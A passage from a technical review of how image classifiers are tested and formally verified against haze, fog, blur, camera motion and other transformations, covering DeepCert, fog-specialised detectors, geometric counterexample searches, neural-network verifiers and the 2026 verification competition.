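Paterson and colleagues tested DeepCert on German speed-limit signs in seven classes, from 30 to 120 km/h, using 4,110 test images of 32 by 32 pixels. They compared six networks, four of which were simple and had accuracies between 0.816 and 0.868 on unchanged images. The other two, 3A and 3B, were convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Their accuracies were 0.988 and 0.984.

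Based on those figures, an engineer would choose 3A. It is more accurate than 3B through most of the haze range, but 3B is more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. Among the four simple networks, 2A is the most accurate on clear images, but others overtake it in even a little haze.

The ranking also depends on the transformation. Network 3B does better than 3A under the contrast change, while 2B does fairly well in haze but badly under contrast. On clear images, 3A and 3B differ by only about 16 pictures, so an engineer who expects thick haze or harsh contrast loses very little accuracy on clear images by choosing 3B. However, the comparison includes only two convolutional networks, so the crossover at 0.7 may be due to chance differences in their training.

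DeepCert also draws a curve for each class, and one of these shows a flaw that is not visible in the overall curve. The 50 km/h signs seem almost immune to haze. At level 1 every picture is the same solid colour, which both convolutional networks label "50 km/h", so they would give the same answer with no sign in view. Because 750 of the test images show 50 km/h signs, the overall accuracy of both networks ends at about 18 percent in total haze, which a reader might mistake for some remaining ability to recognise signs.

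The two networks differ on other classes. Network 3B withstands more haze on 30 km/h signs, and 3A withstands more on 70 km/h signs. At low haze levels, 3B misclassifies a few 70 km/h signs that 3A classifies correctly. Paterson and colleagues suggest that engineers check whether such outliers share a feature, then collect more training pictures like them or add a safeguard to the running system.

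On CIFAR-10 the convolutional networks start at 84 and 85 percent, compared with 47 to 53 percent for the simple networks. They keep a wide lead under most conditions but fall below the simple networks when the blur level exceeds 0.7. Whether this matters depends on how badly the camera can blur a picture, so the 0.7 level must first be matched to a real lens.

### Switching networks as the haze thickens

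If one network is best in clear air and another in fog, a system could include both. Paterson and colleagues propose adding a sensor that estimates the haze and switching networks at the level where their curves cross, but they did not build such a system.

Chaar and Weidl (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling*, give evidence on how much switching could help. They used object detectors, which locate objects in a scene as well as label them. They added synthetic fog of four densities to street images from the self-driving company Waymo, trained a separate detector for each density and one for clear air, and tested every detector in every condition. The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed objects and false detections.

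| Trained in | Clear | Light fog | Moderate | Heavy | Very heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.424 | 0.338 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.141 |
| Light fog | 0.407 | 0.397 | 0.358 | 0.311 | 0.267 |
| Moderate fog | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.358 | 0.327 | 0.293 |
| Heavy fog | 0.336 | 0.357 | 0.347 | 0.324 | 0.295 |
| Very heavy fog | 0.268 | 0.295 | 0.293 | 0.282 | 0.265 |

Chaar and Weidl emphasise the gain in very heavy fog, where the clear-air detector finds 7.6 percent of objects and the one trained for that fog finds 23.2 percent. They conclude that several specialised detectors can beat a single general one, and that three may be enough.

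The table supports a weaker claim, because the detector trained in light fog is never more than 0.028 behind the best choice for any condition. Most of the gain therefore comes from training on some fog, and switching between detectors adds little. Switching also carries a risk, since the score would drop from 0.424 to 0.268 if the sensor wrongly selected the very-heavy-fog detector on a clear day. The natural comparison would be a single detector trained on all five conditions together, which Chaar and Weidl did not train.

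### Rotation and translation together

A camera on a moving car may tilt and shift at the same time. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied changes with three parameters: a rotation by θ degrees and a shift by δu pixels across and δv pixels down. A pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
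v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about a tenth of the image. They compared three ways of searching for an error. A grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all. A random search tried 10 combinations and kept the one the network handled worst. A gradient search took 200 steps from a random start. The table gives the percentage of images that ordinary networks still labelled correctly. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

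| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| Gradient search | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid search | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

Ten random tries beat 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. For pixel changes the result is usually the opposite, with gradients working well and random noise finding almost no counterexamples. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the network's loss against angle and shift and found many small peaks, along with large flat regions on MNIST. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stays there, because with only three parameters it has few directions in which to escape. The small number of parameters also makes it practical to search them with a grid.

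A network can misclassify a photograph at one angle of rotation, classify it correctly at a larger angle and misclassify it again at a still larger one. Binary search can therefore miss the smallest rotation that fools the network, so testing angles in increasing order is safer.

Rotations cause more errors than shifts, and the two together cause more than either alone. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 66 percent when the grid search used only shifts, 25 percent when it used only rotations, and 3 percent when it used both. Cropping does not explain the errors. Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around each picture so that no part of it left the frame, and retrained the networks on these pictures. The grid search still cut CIFAR-10 accuracy to under 7 percent.

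Larger networks have not solved this. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision network, scored below 63 percent when tested on the worst one-pixel image shifts found by a search.

### One distance for several parameters

Engstrom and colleagues looked for any combination of rotation and shift, within fixed limits, that made a classifier fail. Finding the smallest such change is harder, because someone has to decide whether 5 degrees of rotation is a larger or smaller change than 2 pixels of shift.

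In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) measure the length of the path an image follows as it is transformed. They apply the transformation in many small steps and add up the ℓ2 differences between successive images. To compare different images, they divide the total by the norm of the original.

The path length is more informative than the direct difference between the first and last images. If a picture has one white pixel on black, shifting that pixel by one position gives an ℓ2 difference of √2. Shifting it by five also gives √2, because in both cases one pixel turns black and another turns white. The path length for the longer shift is 5√2.

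The ManiFool search resembles DeepFool but restricts each step to a real geometric change. At each step it computes the gradient, finds the small combination of rotation, shift and scaling closest to the gradient's direction, and applies it to the picture. It stops when the label changes. It repeats this process for each of the most likely wrong labels and keeps the shortest path.

Kanbak and colleagues checked ManiFool's results against those of an exhaustive method, Manitest, on 1,000 MNIST digits. ManiFool's average distances were between 1 and 9 percent longer. With rotation, shift and scaling combined, ManiFool took 3.1 seconds per image and Manitest took 29.5. They then applied ManiFool to ImageNet networks, where exhaustive search was too slow, and found that deeper networks withstood larger transformations than shallower ones of the same design.

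Engstrom and colleagues doubt that ManiFool comes close to the true minimum on harder images, because it follows gradients on the same uneven loss surface where their own gradient search failed. They also find its distance harder to interpret than degrees and pixels. The check on digits partly answers the first objection, but nobody has done the same check for the ImageNet scores. An engineer who has the compute for a grid search should use one and report the angle and the shift.

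### Changing the scene and rendering it again

When a bus turns, its side comes into view, and rotating or otherwise rearranging the pixels of the original photograph cannot show that side. Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, therefore change a description of the scene and render the image again.

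The description θ is a list of numbers for features such as the position, angle and colour of each object, the lighting and the camera's position. A renderer R turns it into an image, and the classifier F labels the image. The search looks for the smallest change π to the description that alters the label:

minimise ‖π‖ subject to F(R(θ + π)) ≠ F(R(θ))

A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel changes with each number in the scene description. Multiplying those rates by the classifier's gradient shows how turning the bus slightly, for example, would change the classifier's scores. Existing methods for searching over pixels then need few alterations to search over scene descriptions.

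Jain and colleagues adapted three such searches and ran them on computer models of objects in 12 classes. The photograph classifier VGG-16 labelled 98.6 percent of the original renderings correctly. The adapted Carlini and Wagner method cut that to 48.5 percent, and the other two cut it to 52.9 and 65.7 percent. In a survey, 30 people named the objects in the changed pictures correctly 98 percent of the time.

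Sampling also worked well for rotation. Testing evenly spread rotations of up to 43 degrees in either direction cut accuracy to 27.4 percent, lower than any of the gradient searches did, but needed about five times as many trials for each effective counterexample. When the same sampling was limited to 17 degrees, accuracy was 75.7 percent. Sampling the wider range shows that failures exist, but doesn't identify the smallest rotation that causes one.

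Retraining the network on counterexamples from the adapted Carlini and Wagner search raised its score against a fresh search of the same kind from 48.3 to 87.9 percent and did not reduce its accuracy on unchanged pictures.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that scene features are unlike one another and that one norm, such as the size of π, may not capture how different two scenes are. Any single number that summarizes several parameters has this weakness. Jain and colleagues' method also needs a full model of the scene, which a test set of ordinary photographs does not provide.

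### Are the formulas too crude?

DeepCert's haze has one colour and is equally thick everywhere, whereas in real fog a distant truck fades long before a nearby one. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that realistic haze requires a more complex model and call ε a proxy for its density. They say the search accepts any formula that computes each new pixel from the level and some of the original pixels. They planned to add richer models and to study changes confined to part of the picture, such as raindrops on a lens.

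For fog, the standard richer model is Koschmieder's law, which Chaar and Weidl use:

x′ = x·e^(−βD) + A(1 − e^(−βD))

Here D is the distance from the camera to whatever the pixel shows, β is the density of the fog and A is its colour. The formula is DeepCert's with ε = 1 − e^(−βD), so each pixel's haze level depends on its distance. In what Chaar and Weidl call light fog (β = 0.03 per metre), the haze level is 0.26 for an object 10 metres away and 0.95 for one 100 metres away.

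The law also relates DeepCert's haze levels to distance and fog density. A sign would have a haze level of 0.7, where network 3B overtakes 3A, at 40 metres in light fog or at 10 metres in very heavy fog (β = 0.12). Uniform haze is a reasonable model for a closely cropped traffic sign, because all parts of the sign are at nearly the same distance from the camera. It is a much less reasonable model for whole street scenes, where distances vary.

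To apply the law, researchers need the distance to every pixel, which an ordinary photograph does not record. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) estimates the distances from the image alone, because laser measurements are sparse and do not reach the sky. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) uses a fixed rule instead and warns against treating the result as an accurate depth map. To simulate uneven fog, *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) draws patches of it over aerial photographs with a standard method for generating cloud-like textures.

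The kind of haze can matter more than its thickness. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of detectors that look for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, includes smoke and dust. At the highest severity, smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast in the image (0.0475 and 0.0489), yet one detector found 39 percent of the people through smoke and 6 percent through dust. A haze curve therefore applies only to the kind of haze its formula models, and engineers whose cameras will encounter dust need to test for it separately.

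Some engineers can get the formula for the blur from the camera's manufacturer. In *veriFIRE* (2026), Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues tested a network that detects wildfires from the air, using the sensor manufacturer's model of how a distant point of heat spreads over neighbouring pixels. They varied four parameters together: the fire's position within a pixel in two directions, the width of the blur and the brightness. Their verifier could not handle the manufacturer's function directly, so they trained a small network to imitate it with an error below the sensor's noise.

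The richer model made the problem much harder. With up to four hours for each background image, the verifier found counterexamples for 212 images, proved that none existed for 548 and ran out of time on 1,251. When Refaeli and colleagues varied only the brightness, every case finished within five minutes. In 44 percent of those cases, making the fire up to twice as bright could lower the network's confidence that it was a fire, even though the extra brightness ought to help.

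When a scene is flat, an exact formula describes how camera movement changes its image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives each pixel's value from the camera's position and angle, without a renderer, for surfaces such as traffic signs and runways. It reports weaknesses in standard benchmark networks and in a runway classifier.

### Fog, darkness and rain at once

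Bad weather usually changes an image in several ways at once. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026), Li, Cao and colleagues add combinations of up to three effects to 7,481 street images, choosing from fog that thickens with distance, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground. They test under which conditions a vehicle detector still reaches an F1 score of 0.65. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed vehicles and false detections.

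The ranking of the detectors changes with the weather here too, as Paterson and colleagues saw with models in haze. In clear weather YOLO11s scores 0.782, Faster R-CNN 0.734 and RT-DETR-L 0.699. At a fog level of 0.5 and the lowest light, YOLO11s scores 0.643 and is the only one to miss the requirement, while the other two score 0.663 and 0.667. Its result at this one setting is a poor reason to reject it, because it passes at 3,007 of the 4,201 weather settings, compared with 2,266 for Faster R-CNN and 489 for RT-DETR-L.

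Nine levels for each of three factors give 729 settings to test, and each test runs the detector on the whole set of images. Li and colleagues fit a smooth surface to the scores measured so far, then test the setting expected to settle the most pass-or-fail decisions at other settings. Their method stopped after 69 settings on average. In 188 of 190 runs, it wrongly passed at most 5 percent of the failing settings and wrongly failed at most 5 percent of the passing ones. In the other two runs, it missed one failing setting out of only six or thirteen, so it can still miss failures when few settings fail.

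The surface also gives an estimate of the smallest change that leads to failure in mixed weather. With fog, darkness and rain all at level 1/3 on scales from 0 to 1, the nearest estimated failure for YOLO11s is 0.16 away. This distance treats the full range of fog as equal to the full range of rain only by convention.

A limit measured on one detector does not reliably predict the limit of another. When Li and colleagues used one detector's surface to predict where a different detector would pass, 34.5 percent of the decisions were wrong, compared with 0.95 percent when they used the detector's own surface. A system that switches between detectors would need a separate map for each, covering mixtures of weather as well as fog.

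## Proving that no smaller change works

People who build verifiers argue that testing gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that causes an error, while a safety claim needs a lower bound. A result from Paterson and colleagues supports them. They tested a small network on a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck with added haze, using the usual method of repeatedly halving the range of haze levels, and got a limit of 0.365. The verifier Marabou then found a counterexample at 0.0723, about a fifth of that level.

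The network labels the picture "truck" at haze levels of 0.002, 0.035 and 0.05, and "automobile" at 0.0723, 0.1 and 0.15. It returns to "truck" at 0.18, 0.2 and 0.3 (the published table prints 0.3 as 0.03, evidently a misprint), then changes to "bird" at 0.365.

The halving search missed the first pocket of errors because it never tested a level below 0.25. It started at 0.5, where the label is wrong, and moved to 0.25, where the label is right, so it then searched only between those two levels. The remaining midpoints, 0.375, 0.3125, 0.344 and so on, closed in on 0.365. If the label at 0.25 had been wrong, the next test would have been at 0.125, in the middle of the pocket.

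An engineer who trusted the search would wrongly claim that the classifier labels this picture correctly in any haze up to 0.3. The missed errors occur in light haze, which is probably more common than thick haze where most cameras are used.

On 30 pictures of 70 km/h signs, testing and proof gave the same limits for two small networks. Paterson and colleagues also checked 30 CIFAR-10 pictures and report a disagreement only for the truck, so the quick search usually gets the right answer. Still, 30 agreements out of 30 on the signs are compatible with a disagreement rate of up to about 10 percent. Paterson and colleagues also ran the verifier, Marabou, only on the simplest networks, not on the much more accurate convolutional ones. The network that mislabels the truck classifies only 49 percent of clean CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

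A finer scan would have found this pocket. Testing every 0.002 from zero upwards reaches it on the 37th test, and the whole range takes only 500 runs. That is a sensible precaution for a single parameter such as haze, but it still leaves gaps between the tests, and the number of runs grows quickly with more parameters. A full scan of four parameters with 500 levels each would need 62.5 billion runs.

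### Haze as a list of constraints

A verifier starts from a description of a counterexample and looks for values that fit it. Take an image with pixels x⁰ᵢ, a haze colour c and a maximum haze level p. The description that Paterson and colleagues wrote for Marabou has four parts:

- 0 ≤ ε ≤ p, so the haze level is within the range.
- xᵢ = (1 − ε)x⁰ᵢ + εc for every pixel i, so x is the hazed image.
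- y = M(x), so y holds the scores that the network M gives that image.
- yⱼ ≥ y_correct for at least one wrong label j, so a wrong label ties with the correct one or beats it.

If some set of values fits all four, it includes the haze level and the hazed image, so anyone can check the result by running the network on that image. If no values fit, the network labels the image correctly at every level from 0 to p, including those nobody tested.

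Repeating the query with different values of p narrows the range that contains the smallest level ε*. Halving the range each time is safe here because a counterexample below 0.1 is also below 0.2, so a "yes" at one limit means a "yes" at every higher limit. For the truck, the answer is "yes" at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and "no" at 0.0625. Five more halvings narrow the range to between 0.0703 and 0.0723, and Paterson and colleagues report the upper end.

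Haze suits this method because the original pixels and the haze colour are fixed, so each new pixel is a linear function of ε. The contrast formula divides by 1 − ε, but substituting s = 1/(1 − ε) turns it into 0.5 + s(x − 0.5), which is linear in s apart from the caps at 0 and 1. Blur has no similar substitution because its weights follow a bell curve whose width depends on ε.

### Splitting a network into linear cases

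The constraint y = M(x) is the hard one. Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLU units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Each unit is therefore linear in each of two cases, "on" and "off". Once every unit's case is known, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy.

Suppose a network has a single ReLU unit, and the correct label's lead over its closest rival at haze level ε is

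g(ε) = 1 − 10ε + 20·max(0, ε − 0.15)

When ε is at most 0.15, the unit is off and the lead is 1 − 10ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.1. Above 0.15, the unit is on and the lead is 10ε − 2, which is positive again once ε exceeds 0.2. The verifier solves both cases and finds that ε* is 0.1. A halving search would test 0.5, 0.75 and so on, find the right label every time and wrongly report that haze never makes this network misclassify the image.

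One hundred units can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 10³⁰, which is too many for any program to check one by one. The general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves every instance quickly, so verifiers have to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

One way is mixed-integer programming, which solves systems of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a variable a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, these constraints fix its output h:

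h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the constraints force h to be 0, and when a = 1, they force h to equal z. A standard solver first lets a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear but allows some outputs that the real unit could never produce. If this looser problem has no solution, the solver has ruled out every combination of on and off units. Otherwise, it fixes one unit as on or off and tries again. The closer l and u are to the true range of z, the fewer units the solver has to fix.

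The fastest current verifiers work mainly with bounds. They replace each unit by something simpler that is never larger, or never smaller, than the real output, and calculate the worst lead that could result. Suppose the lead in the example starts at 1.6 instead of 1. Its lowest value is then 0.1, at ε = 0.15, and no counterexample exists. To prove this for haze from 0 to 0.3, a verifier could replace the unit's output by 0. The lead is then at least 1.6 − 10ε, which drops to −1.4 and proves nothing. Replacing the output by ε − 0.15 gives 10ε − 1.4, which is −1.4 at ε = 0 and is no better. But half of ε − 0.15 is also never larger than the real output, and it gives

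1.6 − 10ε + 10(ε − 0.15) = 0.1

at every level, which is a proof. The verifier α,β-CROWN looks for good slopes like this one half by gradient ascent, for all the units in a network together.

When no choice of slopes is enough for a proof, the verifier splits the problem in two and bounds each part separately. It can split either the range of inputs or the two cases of a unit. It drops any part where the bound proves the label correct and splits the others again. This method, called branch and bound, ends with a proof or a counterexample unless it runs out of time.

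### How far a search was from the true minimum

In 2017 Carlini and colleagues used a verifier to check how close a good search comes to the smallest possible change. They tried to get each of ten handwritten digits classified as each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 runs per network and norm. Carlini and Wagner's search supplied a first counterexample. A verifier called Reluplex, whose procedure Marabou later adopted, then repeatedly checked whether a closer one existed, until the size of the smallest change was known to within 0.001.

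Reluplex finished only 38 of the 90 runs in ℓ∞ and 6 in ℓ1, even though the network had fewer than 100 hidden units. Computing the ℓ1 distance requires the absolute difference at each pixel, and the usual encoding, |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, adds one unit for each of the 784 pixels.

The average gap of about 12 percent between the search and the true minimum comes from the 38 finished runs. These were probably the easier ones, since the search's distance averaged 0.042 on them and 0.063 on all 90. In many cases the gap was much larger than average, with the true minimum 30 or 40 percent lower than the search had found.

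The large misses happened because the gradient at the original image pointed away from the nearest counterexample, which led the search to settle on a worse one. A small first step in the right direction was enough to correct this, but random first steps made little difference. Evaluators should therefore not assume that restarting a search from random points will find what the first run missed. If the search missed badly for one wrong label, it often did so for the other wrong labels on the same image.

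The verifier could also confirm that a defence worked. Carlini and colleagues trained a second copy of the network on counterexamples. On the 35 runs that finished for both networks, this training raised the average smallest change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. A stronger search could not overturn that result, but the result covers only a tiny network and a few digits.

### Blur and snow

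When a change has no linear formula, engineers can put a network that imitates it in front of the classifier and verify the two as one. Refaeli and colleagues did this with the small network that imitates their wildfire sensor's blur. Each query checks, for one background image, whether any permitted combination of fire position, blur width and brightness pushes the detector's response below its threshold. A proof covers only the imitated blur, so any difference from the manufacturer's function needs a separate check.

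Snow has no convenient formula. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) instead defines the changes with a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures. The model takes the original image and a short list of numbers that control the change, and the verifier considers every list within a given range. This allows proofs about changes in weather and lighting that nobody can write down as an equation. But a proof covers only the pictures that the model can produce. If the model has learned to produce unrealistic snow, the proof is still correct for those pictures but doesn't show that the classifier is robust to real snow.

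### Lines around a moving camera's pixels

When a camera moves, the value of each pixel follows a curve. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, a pixel in the centre column shows what was f·tan ψ pixels to one side, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 50, a turn of 5 degrees shifts the view there by 4.4 pixels. During the turn, the pixel may go from black to white to grey as it passes over the edge of a sign.

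Verifiers work with straight lines, so researchers enclose each curve between lines above and below it. For example, suppose a pixel's value is t² as the camera moves from t = 0 to t = 1. Finding a line below this curve takes four steps.

1. Sample the curve. At t = 0, 0.5 and 1, the values are 0, 0.25 and 1.
2. Fit a line that is below or touching every sample and as close to them as possible on average. The line 0.5t is one solution. At t = 0.25, however, it is at 0.125 while the curve is at 0.0625, so it is not yet a true lower bound.
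3. Calculate how far the line could be above the curve between samples. From 0 to 0.5, the gap between them is zero at both ends and changes at a rate of at most 0.5. No point is more than 0.25 from an end, so the line is at most 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 too high. From 0.5 to 1, a similar calculation also gives 0.125.
4. Lower the line by that amount. The result, 0.5t − 0.125, is below the curve everywhere.

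The maximum rate of change in step 3 is a Lipschitz constant, which turns a few samples into a guarantee about all the points between them. Smaller intervals would bring the correction closer to the 0.0625 required for the line.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues at Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence extend this method to a camera moving in three dimensions. Earlier versions covered flat changes such as rotating or stretching a picture. Perspective is harder because the formula for each pixel's position divides by depth, so its rate of change grows without limit as depth approaches zero. In their pictures, depth reaches zero only at sideways turns of 72 degrees or more, far outside the range they test. The method assumes a flat subject, such as a road sign, with nothing in front of it.

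Durand and colleagues bound each curve with two lines above and two below, then pass these bounds to a mixed-integer verifier called VENUS. The table shows the percentage of images for which VENUS proved that the label stays correct throughout the motion. The tests used 100 images from each dataset and networks from a verification competition.

| Camera motion | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
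|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Results are best for roll and sideways motion, which under the assumptions here only rotate or slant the picture. Training often includes such changes. Pitch and yaw, however, alter the perspective.

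Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. Its developers had not trained it for robustness. The verifier certified 16 percent of the test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree.

### What an uncertified image means

The lines around the pixel curves enclose every real camera view, but they also enclose pictures that no camera could take, because each pixel can take any value between its own lines regardless of its neighbours. The verifier may fail to certify an image because a real view fools the classifier, because only an impossible picture does, or because time ran out. The runway result therefore does not mean that a 1-degree rotation fools the classifier on 99 percent of the images.

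The timeouts matter most for the traffic signs. There were none for the digits and two for CIFAR-10, but 178 of the 600 traffic-sign cases (six motions for each of 100 images) timed out, so up to 30 percent of the zeros in the traffic-sign column may be unfinished calculations. Durand and colleagues give no timeout count for the runway classifier.

Many of the uncertified images are easy to resolve. When VENUS finds a misclassified picture within the lines, its solution includes a camera angle. An engineer can render the true view at that angle and run the classifier on it. If the label is wrong, the counterexample is real. Trying a grid of other angles would find more counterexamples, and VENUS and the grid together would give a range for the share of images that withstand every rotation up to 1 degree. If the grid fooled the runway classifier on 40 percent of the images, that range would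 be 1 to 60 percent. The published figures give only the lower end. Counterexamples found with Marabou's haze constraints don't need this check, because the constraints describe the hazed images exactly.

Straight lines fit the longer curves produced by wider ranges of motion less tightly. On digits, the certified share falls from 76 percent for a yaw of up to 1 degree to 25 percent for up to 5 degrees and zero for up to 10. Some of that drop comes from the looser fit, and some must reflect a real loss of robustness, since larger turns cause more errors. Splitting the range into short pieces and proving each one separately tightens the fit, but every extra piece takes more time.

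In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) cut that time with a tool called Super-DeepG. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Super-DeepG covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts within the picture, but not changes in perspective. Its predecessor, DeepG, solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel, then repeatedly splits whichever interval has the worst bound.

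Super-DeepG replaces both steps with fixed formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. The best line under a set of samples always touches at least one of them, so the tool takes each sample in turn and works out which slopes keep a line through it below the others. In the t² example, a line through the middle sample can have any slope from 0.5 to 1.5. Cohen and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 526 times with equivalent precision. They also certify networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, that had no special training for geometric changes.

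### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools in an annual competition since 2020. Each instance in the competition is one question about one network, with a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 percent. It proved that no counterexample exists for 1,982 instances and found counterexamples for 1,182. It also won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 instances. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code.

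Almost a third of those instances concern tiny networks that classify sentences, so the 94 percent is a poor guide to results on image classifiers. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six sets of image problems.

| Problem | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
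| ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Indoor objects, camera motion | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |

Network size alone is a bad predictor of difficulty, because the verifier settles every problem on the largest network and leaves the most unsettled on the smallest ones. The 18 ImageNet problems allow changes to anywhere from one pixel to all of them, and the single-pixel problems leave the verifier little to check. Transformers are harder to verify because some of their operations don't split neatly into linear cases.

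The shares don't apply to ordinary pictures either. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer sets, and removed pictures that a simple bound could settle, which makes the problems harder than average. The team also set a time limit of 100 seconds, and longer runs might settle more.

The traffic-sign networks are the closest to a real use, and their results are the most discouraging. These networks restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 to run on cheap hardware. No tool proved any of the 45 instances, which cover nine pictures at five distances each. The camera-motion result looks far better, but the motions are as small as 10 micrometres or 0.00025 degrees. Durand and colleagues allowed the runway camera to move 10,000 times as far.

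The competition also included problems in which a generative model defines the change, in this case by slanting handwritten digits. Six tools settled all 72 instances, with 64 proofs and 8 counterexamples.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one such CIFAR-10 network for the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. It labels 57 percent of unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that 35.5 percent stay correct under every change within the limit. Only 1.3 percent of the 10,000 images remained undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The two best CIFAR-10 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues tested by searching for counterexamples still label about 68 percent of images correctly at the same distance. A better search could lower that figure, whereas the 35.5 percent is a proven minimum, so an engineer has to choose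 between proven robustness and an unproven score nearly twice as high.

Many instances don't need branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, ran a short search for counterexamples and then calculated bounds without splitting. It settled 1,551 instances, a little under half of the winner's total. The same approach is a reasonable first attempt for an engineer without specialist skills.

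Verifiers also have bugs. The competition's organisers give 10 points for a right answer and take away 150 for a wrong one. They counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. A false proof is much harder to notice than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, while the winner managed 123. α,β-CROWN's developers had filtered out most pictures with known counterexamples from that set, so a tool that wrongly reported proofs would probably go unnoticed.

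To catch such errors, the competition includes problems with known answers and others with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check, so that assessors don't have to trust the tool.

### Rounding errors at the boundary

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs that run the same network can therefore assign different labels to the same image when the top scores are nearly equal.

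Earlier competitions dealt with this by letting a counterexample exceed the stated limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the question. The one-unit network above first fails at a haze level of 0.1, so a verifier can prove that it doesn't fail at any level up to 0.09995. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, another tool can submit the failure at 0.1 as a counterexample. The rules would accept both answers, even though they contradict each other.

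Since 2026, the input has had to satisfy the stated limits exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and check the scores. If the wrong label wins outright, the counterexample is valid. If the wrong label's score falls short by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't use that counterexample to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They call the rule a compromise. Their own run of the network also involves rounding, so the verdict on an image this close to the boundary depends on the software.

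Rounding can also undermine proofs. Many verifiers analyze networks as if they computed exactly, but a deployed network rounds at every step, and the order of the steps may vary with the hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) discusses the difficulty of verifying deployed networks. PyRAT, which finished third in 2026, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Engineers can use the verifier to prove that the correct label leads by more than any plausible rounding error. Before they act on a counterexample, they can also save it as an ordinary image file, with 256 levels per colour, and classify it on the hardware that the system will use. Rounding the pixels to those levels sometimes restores the correct label.

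## Counting only changes that people can see through

A verifier can prove that a small change gives an image a new label, but the proof doesn't show that the new label is wrong. If someone blurs a handwritten 3 until it could just as well be an 8, a classifier that labels it an 8 has made no obvious mistake. Hu and colleagues therefore use people as the standard and say that a change shouldn't affect the classifier's decision if it doesn't affect a person's.

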